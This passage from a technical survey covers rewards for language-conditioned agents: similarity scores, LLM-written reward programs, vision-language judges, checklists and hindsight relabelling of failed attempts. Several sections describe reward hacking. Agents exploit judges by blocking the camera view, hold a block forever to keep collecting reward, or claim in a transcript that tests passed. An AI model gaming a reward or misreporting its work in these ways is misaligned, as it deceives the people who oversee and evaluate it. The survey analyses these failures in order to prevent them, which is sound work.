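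Those captions came from the game's own data, and the results were worse when Du and colleagues used a captioner trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. The reward missed 11% of achievements on average, and it missed "chop grass" every time because the people writing the descriptions had mentioned the sapling the agent collected, not the chopping. False positives were common where goals shared words. For instance, an agent that chopped a tree was likely to be rewarded for chopping grass as well. "Put the red block on the green block" and its reverse share all their words, so they would be hard for this kind of reward to distinguish.

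An agent can also exploit a similarity reward even when the score is accurate, by repeating whatever is easiest. Du and colleagues rewarded each goal only once per episode to prevent this. When they removed this rule, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else. Querying the language model for suggestions was the main expense. At 0.02 seconds per query, the queries would have added about 27 hours to a run of five million steps and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues avoided almost all of this time and expense by storing and reusing the answers.

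### Negation, order and unfinished tasks

Huang and colleagues tested similarity rewards by taking instructions that matched a recorded episode, then changing the instruction or the episode so they no longer matched. They put "do not" in front of the instruction, played the episode backwards, swapped the order of two tasks, or cut off the second task. The scores stayed high in all these cases, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could be rewarded for only picking up the tool.

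They proposed a stricter reward, BiMI. It pays only once per instruction, and only if the score passes a threshold $\hat q$, which they set using examples of real successes. It also pays less for instructions that seem to be fulfilled all the time:

$$R = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\; 0\big).$$

Here $p(l)$ is the share of steps on which instruction $l$ passed the threshold in the previous round of training. An instruction that passed on half of all steps would give the agent a reward of at most 0.5.

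The table shows the agents' average scores in three games. The "curiosity" agents got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The similarity scores come from Pixl2R, a model that processes one video frame at a time.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
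| Similarity with BiMI, plus curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Rewarding plain similarity did worse than giving no extra reward in all three games, even though Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on expert play from those games. BiMI helped in two of them. But a fair test of a similarity reward is whether it adds anything to curiosity, which needs no instructions. When added to curiosity, BiMI made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge and a small one in Minigrid, but it lowered the score in Crafter from 19.7 to 11.0.

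### Asking a language model to write the reward

A reward program can specify exactly the details that a similarity score blurs. It can distinguish "red on green" from "green on red", express "not" with an operator, and check for "two blocks on the tray" by counting. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes reward programs as a separate line of work, in which language models translate a task into a sparse or dense reward program.

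In *Text2Reward* (2023), Xie, Zhao and colleagues give a language model an instruction and a short Python description of the objects and measurements available in the simulator. The model returns a program that rewards progress towards the goal. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with these programs did as well as or better than policies trained with expert-written rewards. A person can also watch the trained robot and describe what is wrong, and the model then revises the program.

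*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the revision. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 candidate reward programs. The system trains a policy with each one, picks the program whose policy succeeds most often, and sends GPT-4 a report of how each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 uses the report to write the next 16. The process runs for five rounds, and the final programs beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

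For "put the red block on the green block", a language model might write something like this, with positions in metres and `h` as the height of a block:

```python
def reward(red, green, gripper, holding_red, h):
    target = green + np.array([0, 0, h])
    reach = 1 - np.tanh(5 * norm(gripper - red))
    place = 1 - np.tanh(5 * norm(red - target))
    done = norm(red - target) < 0.01 and not holding_red
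    return reach + 2 * place + 10 * done, done
```

The program rewards the arm for moving the gripper to the red block and for moving that block to the spot on top of the green one. It adds 10 and ends the episode when the red block is in place and the gripper has let go. Each line looks reasonable, and the test for success is sound.

The flaw is in how the lines work together. An arm that holds the red block in exactly the right place earns about 3 per step. If it lets go, it earns 13 once and the episode is over. With 50 steps left and a discount factor of 0.98, holding on is worth

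$$3 \times \frac{1 - 0.98^{50}}{1 - 0.98} \approx 95,$$

so the best policy never lets go. One repair is to pay for changes in progress instead of its level. If $\Phi$ stands for `reach + 2 * place`, the reward for each step becomes $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, plus the bonus for finishing. Holding the block still then costs 0.06 per step.

*Eureka*'s report would expose this flaw, because `place` would be near its maximum while success stayed at zero. This works only because success is measured separately from the partial rewards. *Eureka* designs those rewards, but an engineer still has to supply the measure of success. If that measure ignores the gripper, the search will select a program that teaches the arm to hold the block in place.

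A reward program also has different requirements from a similarity reward. Testing five rounds of 16 candidates means training 80 policies, but the finished program runs in microseconds and needs no pretrained model during training. It needs the positions of the blocks, which are available in a simulator but have to be estimated from camera images. Cachet and colleagues add that language models need a prompt written for each environment and tend to make things up. If a program refers to a measurement that doesn't exist, it will crash and reveal the error, but a program that treats the centre of a block as its underside will run and reward the wrong height.

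### Asking for a verdict

The engineer can also show a model what happened and ask whether the agent followed the instruction. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds that improves itself in this way. One copy of Google's Gemini proposes a task the agent can probably manage from the current state of the game. Gemini also scores the attempt, and the agent trains on its own scored experience, so no programmer has to define success for each game. The weakness is that the same error can affect both the choice of tasks and the scoring. If Gemini can't tell a finished bridge from a half-finished one, it may keep setting bridge-building tasks and rewarding the agent for half-finished bridges.

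In *RoboReward*, a model uses video of a robot to score the final state on a written scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), with 4 reserved for states that miss only one minor requirement. In simulation, policies learned faster from a model trained to predict such progress scores than from one trained to predict only success or failure.

Most robot recordings show successes, so they are poor training data for recognising failure. *RoboReward* creates failures from the same videos by cutting them short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

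Their 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest error of the 22 they tested, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and the full GPT-5 scored 0.81. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did worse than both at 0.89. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, but this ranking is a reason to test them before assuming they are better judges.

The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with three different sources of reward:

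| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| *RoboReward*, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, but the gap between 10% and 50% probably isn't. Gemini Robotics-ER gave the maximum score to an arm that had missed the handle of a closed drawer, and to one that was still holding the monkey above the towel.

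The model judged each episode once, at the end. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, so if most episodes ran to the limit, the model made fewer than 100 judgements. A person can easily make that many, and the person's rewards worked better. Automatic judgements save more labour when there are many tasks or when training takes thousands of episodes.

### Judging every step

In *SOLE-R1*, an 8-billion-parameter model processes video of a robot as it moves, writes a short explanation of what has changed, and gives a progress score from −100 to 100. This score is the robot's only reward. The robot starts with random movements and gets no demonstrations. Robots trained this way reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 provided the scores and 5 when Gemini 3 Pro did.

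*SOLE-R1* reviewed 100 episodes by hand and sorted the errors by main cause. Each column covers only part of those episodes, so small differences mean little.

| Main cause of the error | *SOLE-R1* | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Accepted something that only looked like progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |
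| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. An agent can learn to cause these errors, for instance by moving the gripper between the camera and the block. *SOLE-R1*'s most common mistake was missing real progress, which slows learning but gives the agent nothing to exploit.

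Training choices account for part of this difference. Policies exploited the model more often when the team trained it only on expert recordings and the same recordings played in reverse, because it had not seen enough real failures, such as a gripper hovering beside a handle. Removing general spatial reasoning exercises had a similar effect. Without the written explanations, the rewards became flat and noisy, so more robots failed to learn at all.

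### Checklists for language-model agents

A language-model agent leaves a transcript of messages, tool calls and results, which a second language model can judge. A vague question such as "was this good?" gives the judge a lot of freedom, so designers often break the instruction into a checklist. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

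$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extract a checklist from each instruction. A language model judges the items, with help from small programs where code can check them. A program can verify "exactly three examples", for instance, more reliably than a model can. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting rewards and compared this approach with other training methods on five benchmarks. Only the checklist method improved results on all five, including gains of 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both measure instruction following.

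Checklists can reward partial completion too much. Suppose the list for the blocks has three items: the red block is on the green one (weight 2), the blue block hasn't moved (weight 1), and the gripper is empty (weight 1). An arm that does nothing scores 2 out of 4. An arm that tries to build the stack and knocks the blue block over may score only 1. Early in training, the arm can therefore improve its score most easily by doing nothing. Multiplying the whole score by the first item would prevent this, but the reward would then stay at zero until the arm first got the red block onto the green one.

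Judging transcripts carries a further risk because the agent writes part of the evidence. A judge that reads only the final message can't tell whether "I ran the tests and they passed" is true. It needs the test output, preferably recorded by a system that the agent can't edit.

### When the judge ignores which object

*RoboReward*'s scoring instructions give "wrong object was handled" as an example of a 1, the lowest score, but Luo and colleagues found that the trained model doesn't follow this rule. On their task of opening the middle drawer, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.95 both for episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and for successes. Training a policy on these scores raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6, much like the training on Robometer described earlier.

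The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. Before training, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. After training in simulation on Robometer's scores, it did so in 24.2%, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's own check. Success rose in both cases, to 17.5% with Robometer's scores and 20.0% with the simulator's check.

Two further tests suggest why. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one. It rewarded opening a drawer without distinguishing which drawer the instruction named. In the stacking task, training had raised wrong-cube stacks to 69%. When they swapped the positions of the two cubes, training with the same reward model eliminated wrong-cube stacks. Robometer had been giving higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one particular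 position, whichever cube that was. A test with only one layout could therefore make the same reward model look excellent or terrible, depending on the layout.

### Remedies

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to use a stricter threshold. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model asked for a plain yes or no judged robot videos successful too often. Counting an episode as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false positives among 40 hand-labelled episodes. This works if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which was not the case in the drawer task. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, and in one set of tests this happened in 89% of wrong-drawer episodes but only 73% of successes.

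Changing the prompt also takes little effort. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* uses demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt. Luo and colleagues tried a simpler change, scoring each episode under the correct instruction and again under one that named the wrong drawer, then using the difference as the reward. This failed because wrong-drawer episodes then ranked above successes. They also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but this failed because successful robots often nudged the other drawers.

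Re-rendering the episode with the unnamed objects back in their original places did work, as it had in the earlier drawer experiment in simulation. On the stacking task, it raised success from 19% to 82%, and the agent never stacked the wrong cube. On the real arm, policies trained with it opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The method needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't correct rewards during training on a physical robot.

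Luo and colleagues also found that gentler training only delays the problem. Their method of checking the reward model before training is more useful. The check takes 120 to 512 episodes from the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It correctly predicted whether wrong-object behaviour would increase in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance.

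Another option is to use the judge only once. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), robots first record 60 attempts at each task, such as stacking a can on a cube. A reward model then scores up to ten frames from each attempt, and the attempt is judged by the average of its three best scores. The policy learns to imitate the best attempts, with extra copies of those that scored highest. Some promising attempts are cut off shortly after their scores peak, and poor ones are discarded. A general vision-language model gave mixed results as the judge, while one trained to estimate robot progress helped more consistently. Since the policy never trains against the judge directly, it can't keep searching for new mistakes in the judge to exploit. It will still copy any of the 60 attempts that the judge wrongly scored highly, such as one where the gripper held the can above the cube for three frames and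 then dropped it.

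## Learning from failed attempts by changing the sentence

A robot that imitates only its best attempts discards nearly all its experience early in training. But an arm that fails to put the red block on the green one has often done something else, such as pushing two blocks together. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced for target positions, stores a failed attempt a second time, labeled with a goal that it did reach.

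This works because the goal affects only the reward. Opening the gripper makes a block fall in the same way whatever the instruction was. The agent keeps its experience in a replay buffer as transitions $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, g)$. An algorithm such as Q-learning uses them to estimate $Q(s, a, g)$, the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ with goal $g$. For each transition, it moves this estimate towards

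$$r(s_{t+1}, g) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a', g).$$

An engineer can replace $g$ with another goal $g'$, recompute the reward, and keep the rest of the transition unchanged. The algorithm only has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

When the goal is a point in space, the replacement goal $g'$ is the point where the box ended up. Choosing $g'$ is harder when the goal is a sentence, because a person or a program has to look at the episode and describe what the agent accomplished.

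### The same attempt under another sentence

Suppose the instruction $g$ is "put the red block on the green block", but the arm picks up the blue block and leaves it beside the red one. A suitable new sentence $g'$ is "put the blue block next to the red block". The last four steps then appear in the buffer twice:

| Action | Stored at first | Added by relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gripper on the blue block | $(s_1, a_1, 0, s_2, g)$ | $(s_1, a_1, 0, s_2, g')$ |
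| Lift it | $(s_2, a_2, 0, s_3, g)$ | $(s_2, a_2, 0, s_3, g')$ |
| Carry it towards the red block | $(s_3, a_3, 0, s_4, g)$ | $(s_3, a_3, 0, s_4, g')$ |
| Set it down beside the red block | $(s_4, a_4, 0, s_5, g)$ | $(s_4, a_4, 1, s_5, g')$ |

The agent learns from the first copy only that these actions earned nothing, but it learns from the second that setting the block down is worth 1 under the new sentence. With a discount factor of 0.98, the three earlier actions come to be worth 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. The second copy also provides the language encoder's first training signal about what "blue" and "next to" refer to.

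The agent also needs to store episodes under sentences that did not come true. If it stored them only under sentences that came true, the last step would always earn a reward of 1, and the network could predict this without using the sentence. Storing a third copy of the episode under "put the blue block on the red block", with a reward of 0 at every step, prevents this because the same action then earns different rewards under different sentences.

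Storing attempts under sentences that are false of the outcome also keeps the agent from overestimating actions that succeed by luck. Suppose that dropping the blue block from a height leaves it beside the red one 20% of the time. If the agent stores a drop under "put the blue block next to the red block" only when the block lands there, dropping will seem to work every time. If it also stores the other 80% of drops under that sentence, with a reward of 0, the estimated success rate falls to 20%.

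### A program that knows the answer

The simplest source of new sentences is a program with access to the simulator. Chan and colleagues used such a program, which they call a teacher, throughout their comparison of encoders. When their agent reaches an object in the Doom environment, the teacher samples an instruction that fits this object and stores the episode under that instruction with a reward of 1. It also stores the episode with a reward of 0 under an instruction that fits only some other object. They found these negative examples necessary. If the agent reaches no object, the teacher stores only the negative example. They tried adding "Reach no object" as a positive example, but it didn't help.

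In a large room with seven objects, the agent succeeded 80% of the time with this advice and 8% without it. An agent advised during only the first 1% of training frames still succeeded 73% of the time on training instructions and 66% on held-out ones, compared with 76% on held-out ones for the fully advised agent. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gap between 80% and 8% is too large to plausibly be noise.

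In a smaller room with five objects, the agent reached 73% without advice after 16 million frames, and 83% with it. Relabelling apparently matters most when chance successes are too rare for learning to start. That would also explain why so little advice was enough, since an agent that has begun to succeed can keep learning from its own rewards.

Jiang and colleagues also use a program to supply the sentences, but many sentences are usually true of a scene with five balls, and most of them were true before the agent did anything. In the block example, "the green block is far from the blue block" may describe the final state correctly even though the arm did nothing to bring it about. Their method, hindsight instruction relabelling, therefore counts only sentences that a step turned from false to true, like the reward described earlier. The agent stores that step under each of these sentences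 with a reward of 1. It also stores each step under up to four sentences that came true later in the episode, with a smaller reward the longer they took. With their discount factor of 0.9, a step three moves before the success gets about 0.73. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the true expected return, but it was good enough to learn from. They describe relabelling as critical to the performance of the lower policy, which moves the balls. The program that supplied the sentences was the main bottleneck in training time.

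### Captions learned from the agent's own successes

A real kitchen has no program that captions what the agent did. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) instead gets its captions from the agent's successes. Whenever the agent carries out an instruction, the final state and the instruction form a correctly labelled pair. A second network learns from these pairs to produce an instruction from a state, then writes new instructions for the failed attempts.

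The test used a grid world with ten objects per room and instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The caption network began relabelling failed attempts after 1,000 successes, when it got about 18% of whole instructions right, and its accuracy eventually reached 78%. By the end of training, the agent succeeded about 40% of the time, nearly as often as one given perfect captions by a program. Without relabelling, it still succeeded about 10% of the time after five million steps. Better captions lead to more successes, which provide more labelled pairs for training the caption network.

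Unlike ordinary hindsight replay, this method needs some successes before the agent can learn any captions. A block-stacking agent would soon have examples for "next to" but perhaps none for "on", and its caption network would then have no basis for describing an accidental stack correctly. Cideron and colleagues also note that the network can't produce instructions with "not" or "or", since a single final state doesn't show which alternatives would have been acceptable.

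Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, moved the idea to a simulated robot arm that has to touch one of two objects. Their caption network receives the whole sequence of states, and the agent relabels an episode only if the arm touched the wrong object. On the hardest version, with nine colours and three shapes, learned captions led to much better results than correct ones from a program:

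| Task | Source of new sentences | Success without relabelling | Success with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, seven objects | Program | 8% | 80% |
| Cideron and colleagues, ten objects | Program | about 10% | about 40% |
| Cideron and colleagues, ten objects | Learned captions | about 10% | nearly 40% |
| Röder and colleagues, hardest version | Program | about 40% | about 30% |
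| Röder and colleagues, hardest version | Learned captions | about 40% | about 65% |

Röder and colleagues suggest that the learned captions were more varied and that their errors made the policy more robust. They also suspect that relabelling can mislead an agent that understood the instruction but moved badly. If the arm aims for the green cube and bumps into the blue one, relabelling treats that clumsy movement as a good way to reach the blue cube.

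These results are not enough to conclude that wrong captions are better than right ones. In a separate comparison of word encodings, the same study reports 40% for learned captions and 22% for the program on this version. Learned captions again did better, but the figures are quite different from those in the first comparison. On the easiest version, neither kind of relabelling changed the final success rate much.

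### Relabelling the instructions of a language model

When the policy is a language model, its actions are words. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model answer reasoning questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If the answer is wrong, they change "correct" to "wrong" in the instruction and keep the answer. They then use ordinary supervised training to teach the model to produce each answer from its question and its new instruction.

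A contrastive loss, like the one Myers and colleagues used to match sentences with images, provides the negative examples. The loss falls when an answer becomes more likely given its own question and instruction than given the others in the batch. This discourages the model from giving the same answer regardless of the instruction.

On 12 reasoning tasks, the average success rate was about 68%, compared with 56% for a method that trained only on correct answers and 35% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. More than half of the 12-point lead over training on correct answers comes from two tasks in which the model must track five or seven objects as people swap them.

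This relabelling teaches a language model less than it teaches the block-stacking robot. A robot that fails to stack the blocks can still learn how to put the blue block next to the red one, which is useful, but a model that learns to give wrong answers on request learns only what to avoid when someone asks for a correct one.

*RELACE* (2026) uses hindsight to judge individual actions rather than to create new training goals. It adds the final outcome to a language agent's prompt and recomputes the probability of each action the agent took. The change in probability helps estimate how much credit that action deserves.

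### Pretrained models as captioners

Vision-language models can now describe a robot's failures without examples from that robot. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one while fine-tuning robot policies. If a robot told to "Put the green container in the bowl" puts the tape in instead, the model can relabel the attempt as "put the tape in the bowl".

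Their learning algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same instruction. If attempt $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its training signal is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all eight attempts at stacking fail, every $\hat A_i$ is 0 and the policy learns nothing. Suppose two of the eight left blue next to red. Scored under that sentence, these two get about +1.7 each and the other six get −0.6. The group therefore supplies its own negative examples, which is why all its attempts must share one new sentence.

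GRPO learns from attempts by its current policy at the current instruction, so a changed instruction requires a correction. The exact correction multiplies together, for all steps so far, the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)},$$

where $o_t$ is the robot's observation. The median ratio for a single step was 0.94. Even if every step had this ratio, the product after 100 steps would be only 0.002, and the median product in their data was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Nearly all the relabelled data would count for nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the current step's ratio and accept a small bias.

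On simulated tasks that differed from the robot's demonstrations, relabelling matched GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps instead of about 30. It also outperformed GRPO combined with Robometer progress scores, which are based only on the original instruction. On a real arm, relabelling raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. The fivefold reduction in training steps accounts only for robot attempts, not the compute needed to run a captioning model with 235 billion parameters.

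A language model can do the same job if the environment provides a text record. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the model a step-by-step log from Craftax, a survival game, and ask what instruction the agent was following. Their agent did better than the baselines on nearly all the game's original instructions. But the reward for each new instruction is computed from the similarity between two text vectors, so the agent can be rewarded at the wrong moment even when the label is right.

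Office and web agents leave transcripts that are even easier to relabel. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The agent fails the original request, but its transcript is a sound comparison of suppliers. One language model writes a new request that the transcript satisfies, and a different model has to confirm the match. Fine-tuning on both successful and relabelled transcripts raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over fine-tuning on successful ones alone. Relabelling 3,000 transcripts cost about three dollars.

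Ding tested models from 2024, which failed most of the web tasks. Better agents have fewer failures to learn from, and those may be harder to use. When Ding repeated the process with the improved model's own failures, the share of usable transcripts fell from 71.5% to 66.0% over three rounds, and the last round improved the model by only 0.3 points.

### Detecting wrong captions

Cideron and colleagues tested how much wrong captions matter by randomly changing words in a program's correct captions. Each caption had four attributes, such as colour and size. When each attribute had a 50% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of captions were entirely right ($0.5^4 \approx 0.06$), but the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect captions. One reason is that fewer than two attributes were usually enough to identify an object. Random errors may also do less harm than consistent ones, as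 with faulty rewards. The agent can still learn the word "blue" if it remains the most common label for blue objects.

Ding's results for a 7-billion-parameter model suggest less tolerance:

| Training data | Invalid new requests | Success on held-out web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled, two different judges | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Relabelled, one judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Relabelled, no confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |
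| Failures with random new requests | – | 20.4% |
| Successes only | – | 17.8% |

Even random requests gave better results than successes alone, so some of the 8.7-point gain probably has little to do with accurate labels. People checked only 137 and 169 of the accepted requests to obtain the first two error rates, so the difference between those rates could be due to chance.

An engineer can estimate caption errors by holding back some successful episodes and checking whether the captioner reproduces their instructions. Cideron and colleagues recommend relabelling failures only once this accuracy is high enough, although starting earlier did no harm in their grid world. The test marks "put the red block next to the blue block" as wrong if the original sentence named the blocks in the opposite order. It also uses only successes, while the captioner will have to describe failures, such as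 a block balanced half on another. A person should therefore also check a random sample of relabelled failures.

A separate goal-achievement function can check every label. Xu and colleagues first ask their vision-language model what the robot did, then ask in a separate query whether each attempt achieved the described outcome. The model can answer that nothing meaningful happened or that it is unsure, and removing any of these options reduced the gains. Because the same model answers both queries, it may repeat a mistake about which block is on top. Ding uses two models from different companies to reduce this risk.

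*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a more demanding check, in which a language model rewrites the task to fit a failed transcript and the agent then attempts the new task from the start. About half of the failures become successes. If the agent fails again, the new task may describe the transcript poorly, or the agent may have reached its original result by luck.

### When easy goals crowd out hard ones

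Relabelling can only describe outcomes the agent has reached. If no attempt ends with one block on another, no accurate caption will contain "on". If the arm has learned to push blocks together, relabelling will turn almost every failed stack into another example of "next to", and the replay buffer will fill with attempts that show a skill the arm already has.

The average success rate can hide a policy's failure to learn one type of sentence. The policy that Akakzia and colleagues trained directly on sentences succeeded 76% of the time without ever stacking a block. An engineer should plot success separately for each type of sentence and count how often each type appears among the relabelled episodes. If the count for "next to" keeps growing while the count for "on" stays at zero, more relabelling won't help. The arm needs attempts that start with blocks already stacked or in the gripper.

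Several methods try to limit the problem in advance. Xu and colleagues relabel only groups with a low average reward, so the extra examples become rarer as the robot improves. In Craftax, Zhang and colleagues sort new instructions by the agent's past success and prioritize those it sometimes completes. In Cideron and colleagues' buffer, the balance shifted without intervention. Excluding attempts that ran out of time, relabelled episodes fell from 40% to 15% of the data, while real successes rose from 10% to 60%.

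Training on easy goals can help an agent learn the intended task. Chan and colleagues also used a grid world where the agent had to reach coloured goal squares and avoid lava. They first trained an agent using only descriptions of undesirable outcomes, such as "Reach red lava". It then learned more quickly than an untrained agent how to reach the goal squares, presumably because it already knew how to move to a chosen square. With six lava squares, the agent reached 80% success when the teacher described every outcome, compared with 63% when the teacher described only desirable ones.

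### True sentences that nobody would ask for

The sentence "Keep the green block on the table" may be true of every failed attempt. An arm that never moves satisfies it, so the agent learns nothing about moving blocks from it. Jiang and colleagues' rule removes such sentences because they were already true when the attempt began. Another test is to run a policy that does nothing and discard any sentence it satisfies.

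Other sentences describe real changes that are too specific to be useful, such as "move the blue block four centimetres to the left and turn it slightly". Ding tells the language model to write something a user might naturally request, about as complex as the original task. Ding also grouped the requests by meaning to see whether relabelling had shifted the mix of tasks. The relabelled requests covered 14 of 18 groups, while the successful transcripts covered 11. Comparing the relabelled requests with a log of real users' requests in the same way would show whether the agent is practising tasks people want.

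Relabelling a failed attempt with a sentence that people would rarely use as an instruction can still help training. Xu and colleagues' robot could not close a microwave at first, and some of its failed attempts were relabelled "Pull the microwave door open", which is the opposite of what the user wanted but involves the same door. With relabelling, the robot learned to close the microwave 60% of the time, while its success rate stayed at zero with GRPO alone. Training once with a type of sentence and once without it, then comparing success on the instructions people do give, is a better test of its value than whether anyone would ask for it.

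## Testing new wordings and the limits of a fixed vocabulary

People will give the agent instructions it never practised. They may combine familiar words in a new way, use another word for a block, change the sentence structure, or ask for an object or relation that training didn't include. A single success rate on "unseen instructions" mixes these four kinds of novelty. Each needs a different fix, so an engineer needs a separate held-out set for each one.

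### One held-out set for each kind

For new combinations, the simplest split removes one cell from the grid of stacking sentences:

| Block to move | Onto red | Onto green | Onto blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | **test** | train |
| Green | train | – | train |
| Blue | train | train | – |

The agent never trains on "put the red block on the green block", but it has put the red block on the blue block and the blue block on the green block, so it has seen every word in the position where the test uses it. Removing the whole top row would make the test harder, because "red" would then be in a new position, as in Jiang and colleagues' held-out "red" instructions.

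The engineer also has to keep the held-out sentence out of the rest of the system. Hindsight relabelling will add it to the training data the first time the arm accidentally stacks red on green, unless the engineer blocks that label. A reward model or translator trained on all six sentences would also leak it.

The other kinds of novelty need sentences that differ from a training sentence in one respect. If the agent has trained on "put the red block on the green block", the tests could be:

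| Kind of novelty | Test sentence | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New word for a known thing | "Put the crimson block on the green block" | Goal, scene and sentence form |
| New sentence form | "On the green block, put the red block" | Goal, scene and words |
| New object | "Put the red block on the yellow block" | Relation and sentence form |
| New relation | "Put the red block to the left of the green block" | Objects and starting scene |

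The second sentence uses only training words but names the colours in the opposite order. If the encoder has learned that the first colour named identifies the block to move, the arm will go to the green block.

A robot arm may fail on a new object or relation because it never learned the movement, rather than because of the language. If the policy also accepts goals in another form, such as target coordinates, giving it the same goal in that form can separate the two causes.

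Each test should start from the same block positions used with the training sentence and record which block the gripper went to and whether it finished the task. With 50 attempts per sentence and success near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two sentences' success rates is about 20 percentage points. Halving that margin takes about 200 attempts per sentence.

### New words for known things

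A synonym test needs controls, and Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, provide a good set. They tested the robot policy GR00T N1.7 in a simulated scene with two black bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet. The robot had to put one of them on a plate, and only the landmark in the instruction identified which. These are the results when they varied the word "cabinet":

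| Landmark in the instruction | Gripper reached cabinet bowl | Gripper reached stove bowl | Cabinet task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Five synonyms, such as "sideboard" | 89% | 0% | 68% |
| Three made-up words | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| "Hob", a new word for the stove | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No landmark | 10% | 0% | 4% |

The robot went to the right bowl for most synonyms and almost never for made-up words, so it was using what the synonyms mean. In 54 of the 81 failed attempts with synonyms, the gripper reached the right bowl but the robot didn't finish the task, and it never went to the wrong bowl. The 68% alone can therefore make it look as if the robot didn't know the words.

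A synonym test is easy to misread without made-up words for comparison. On another task, where the landmark was a ramekin, the robot succeeded 13% of the time with synonyms and 71% with made-up words, so it can't have been relying on the word's meaning in the ordinary way. On a task with a drawer, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with either, so that task can't show whether the robot understands the synonyms. Removing the landmark altogether hardly affected success on five of the ten tasks in the set.

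Changing a single word can greatly change how often a policy succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that the policy π0.5 turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate on one task by 56 percentage points. For its predecessor π0, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points. Watts and Cui were searching for large effects, so these examples show how severe the problem can be without establishing how common it is.

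Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested wording more broadly in *LIBERO-Para*, rewriting ten LIBERO instructions in 4,092 ways. Some versions change only the words for the action, some change only those for the object, and 72% change both. Success fell by 22 to 52 points across seven model configurations, mostly because of the object words. They attribute 80% to 96% of failures to the robot pursuing the wrong task. The failures with Kurihara and Sunamoto's cabinet synonyms were different, which is a good reason to record which object the robot chooses in any new test.

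### New sentence forms

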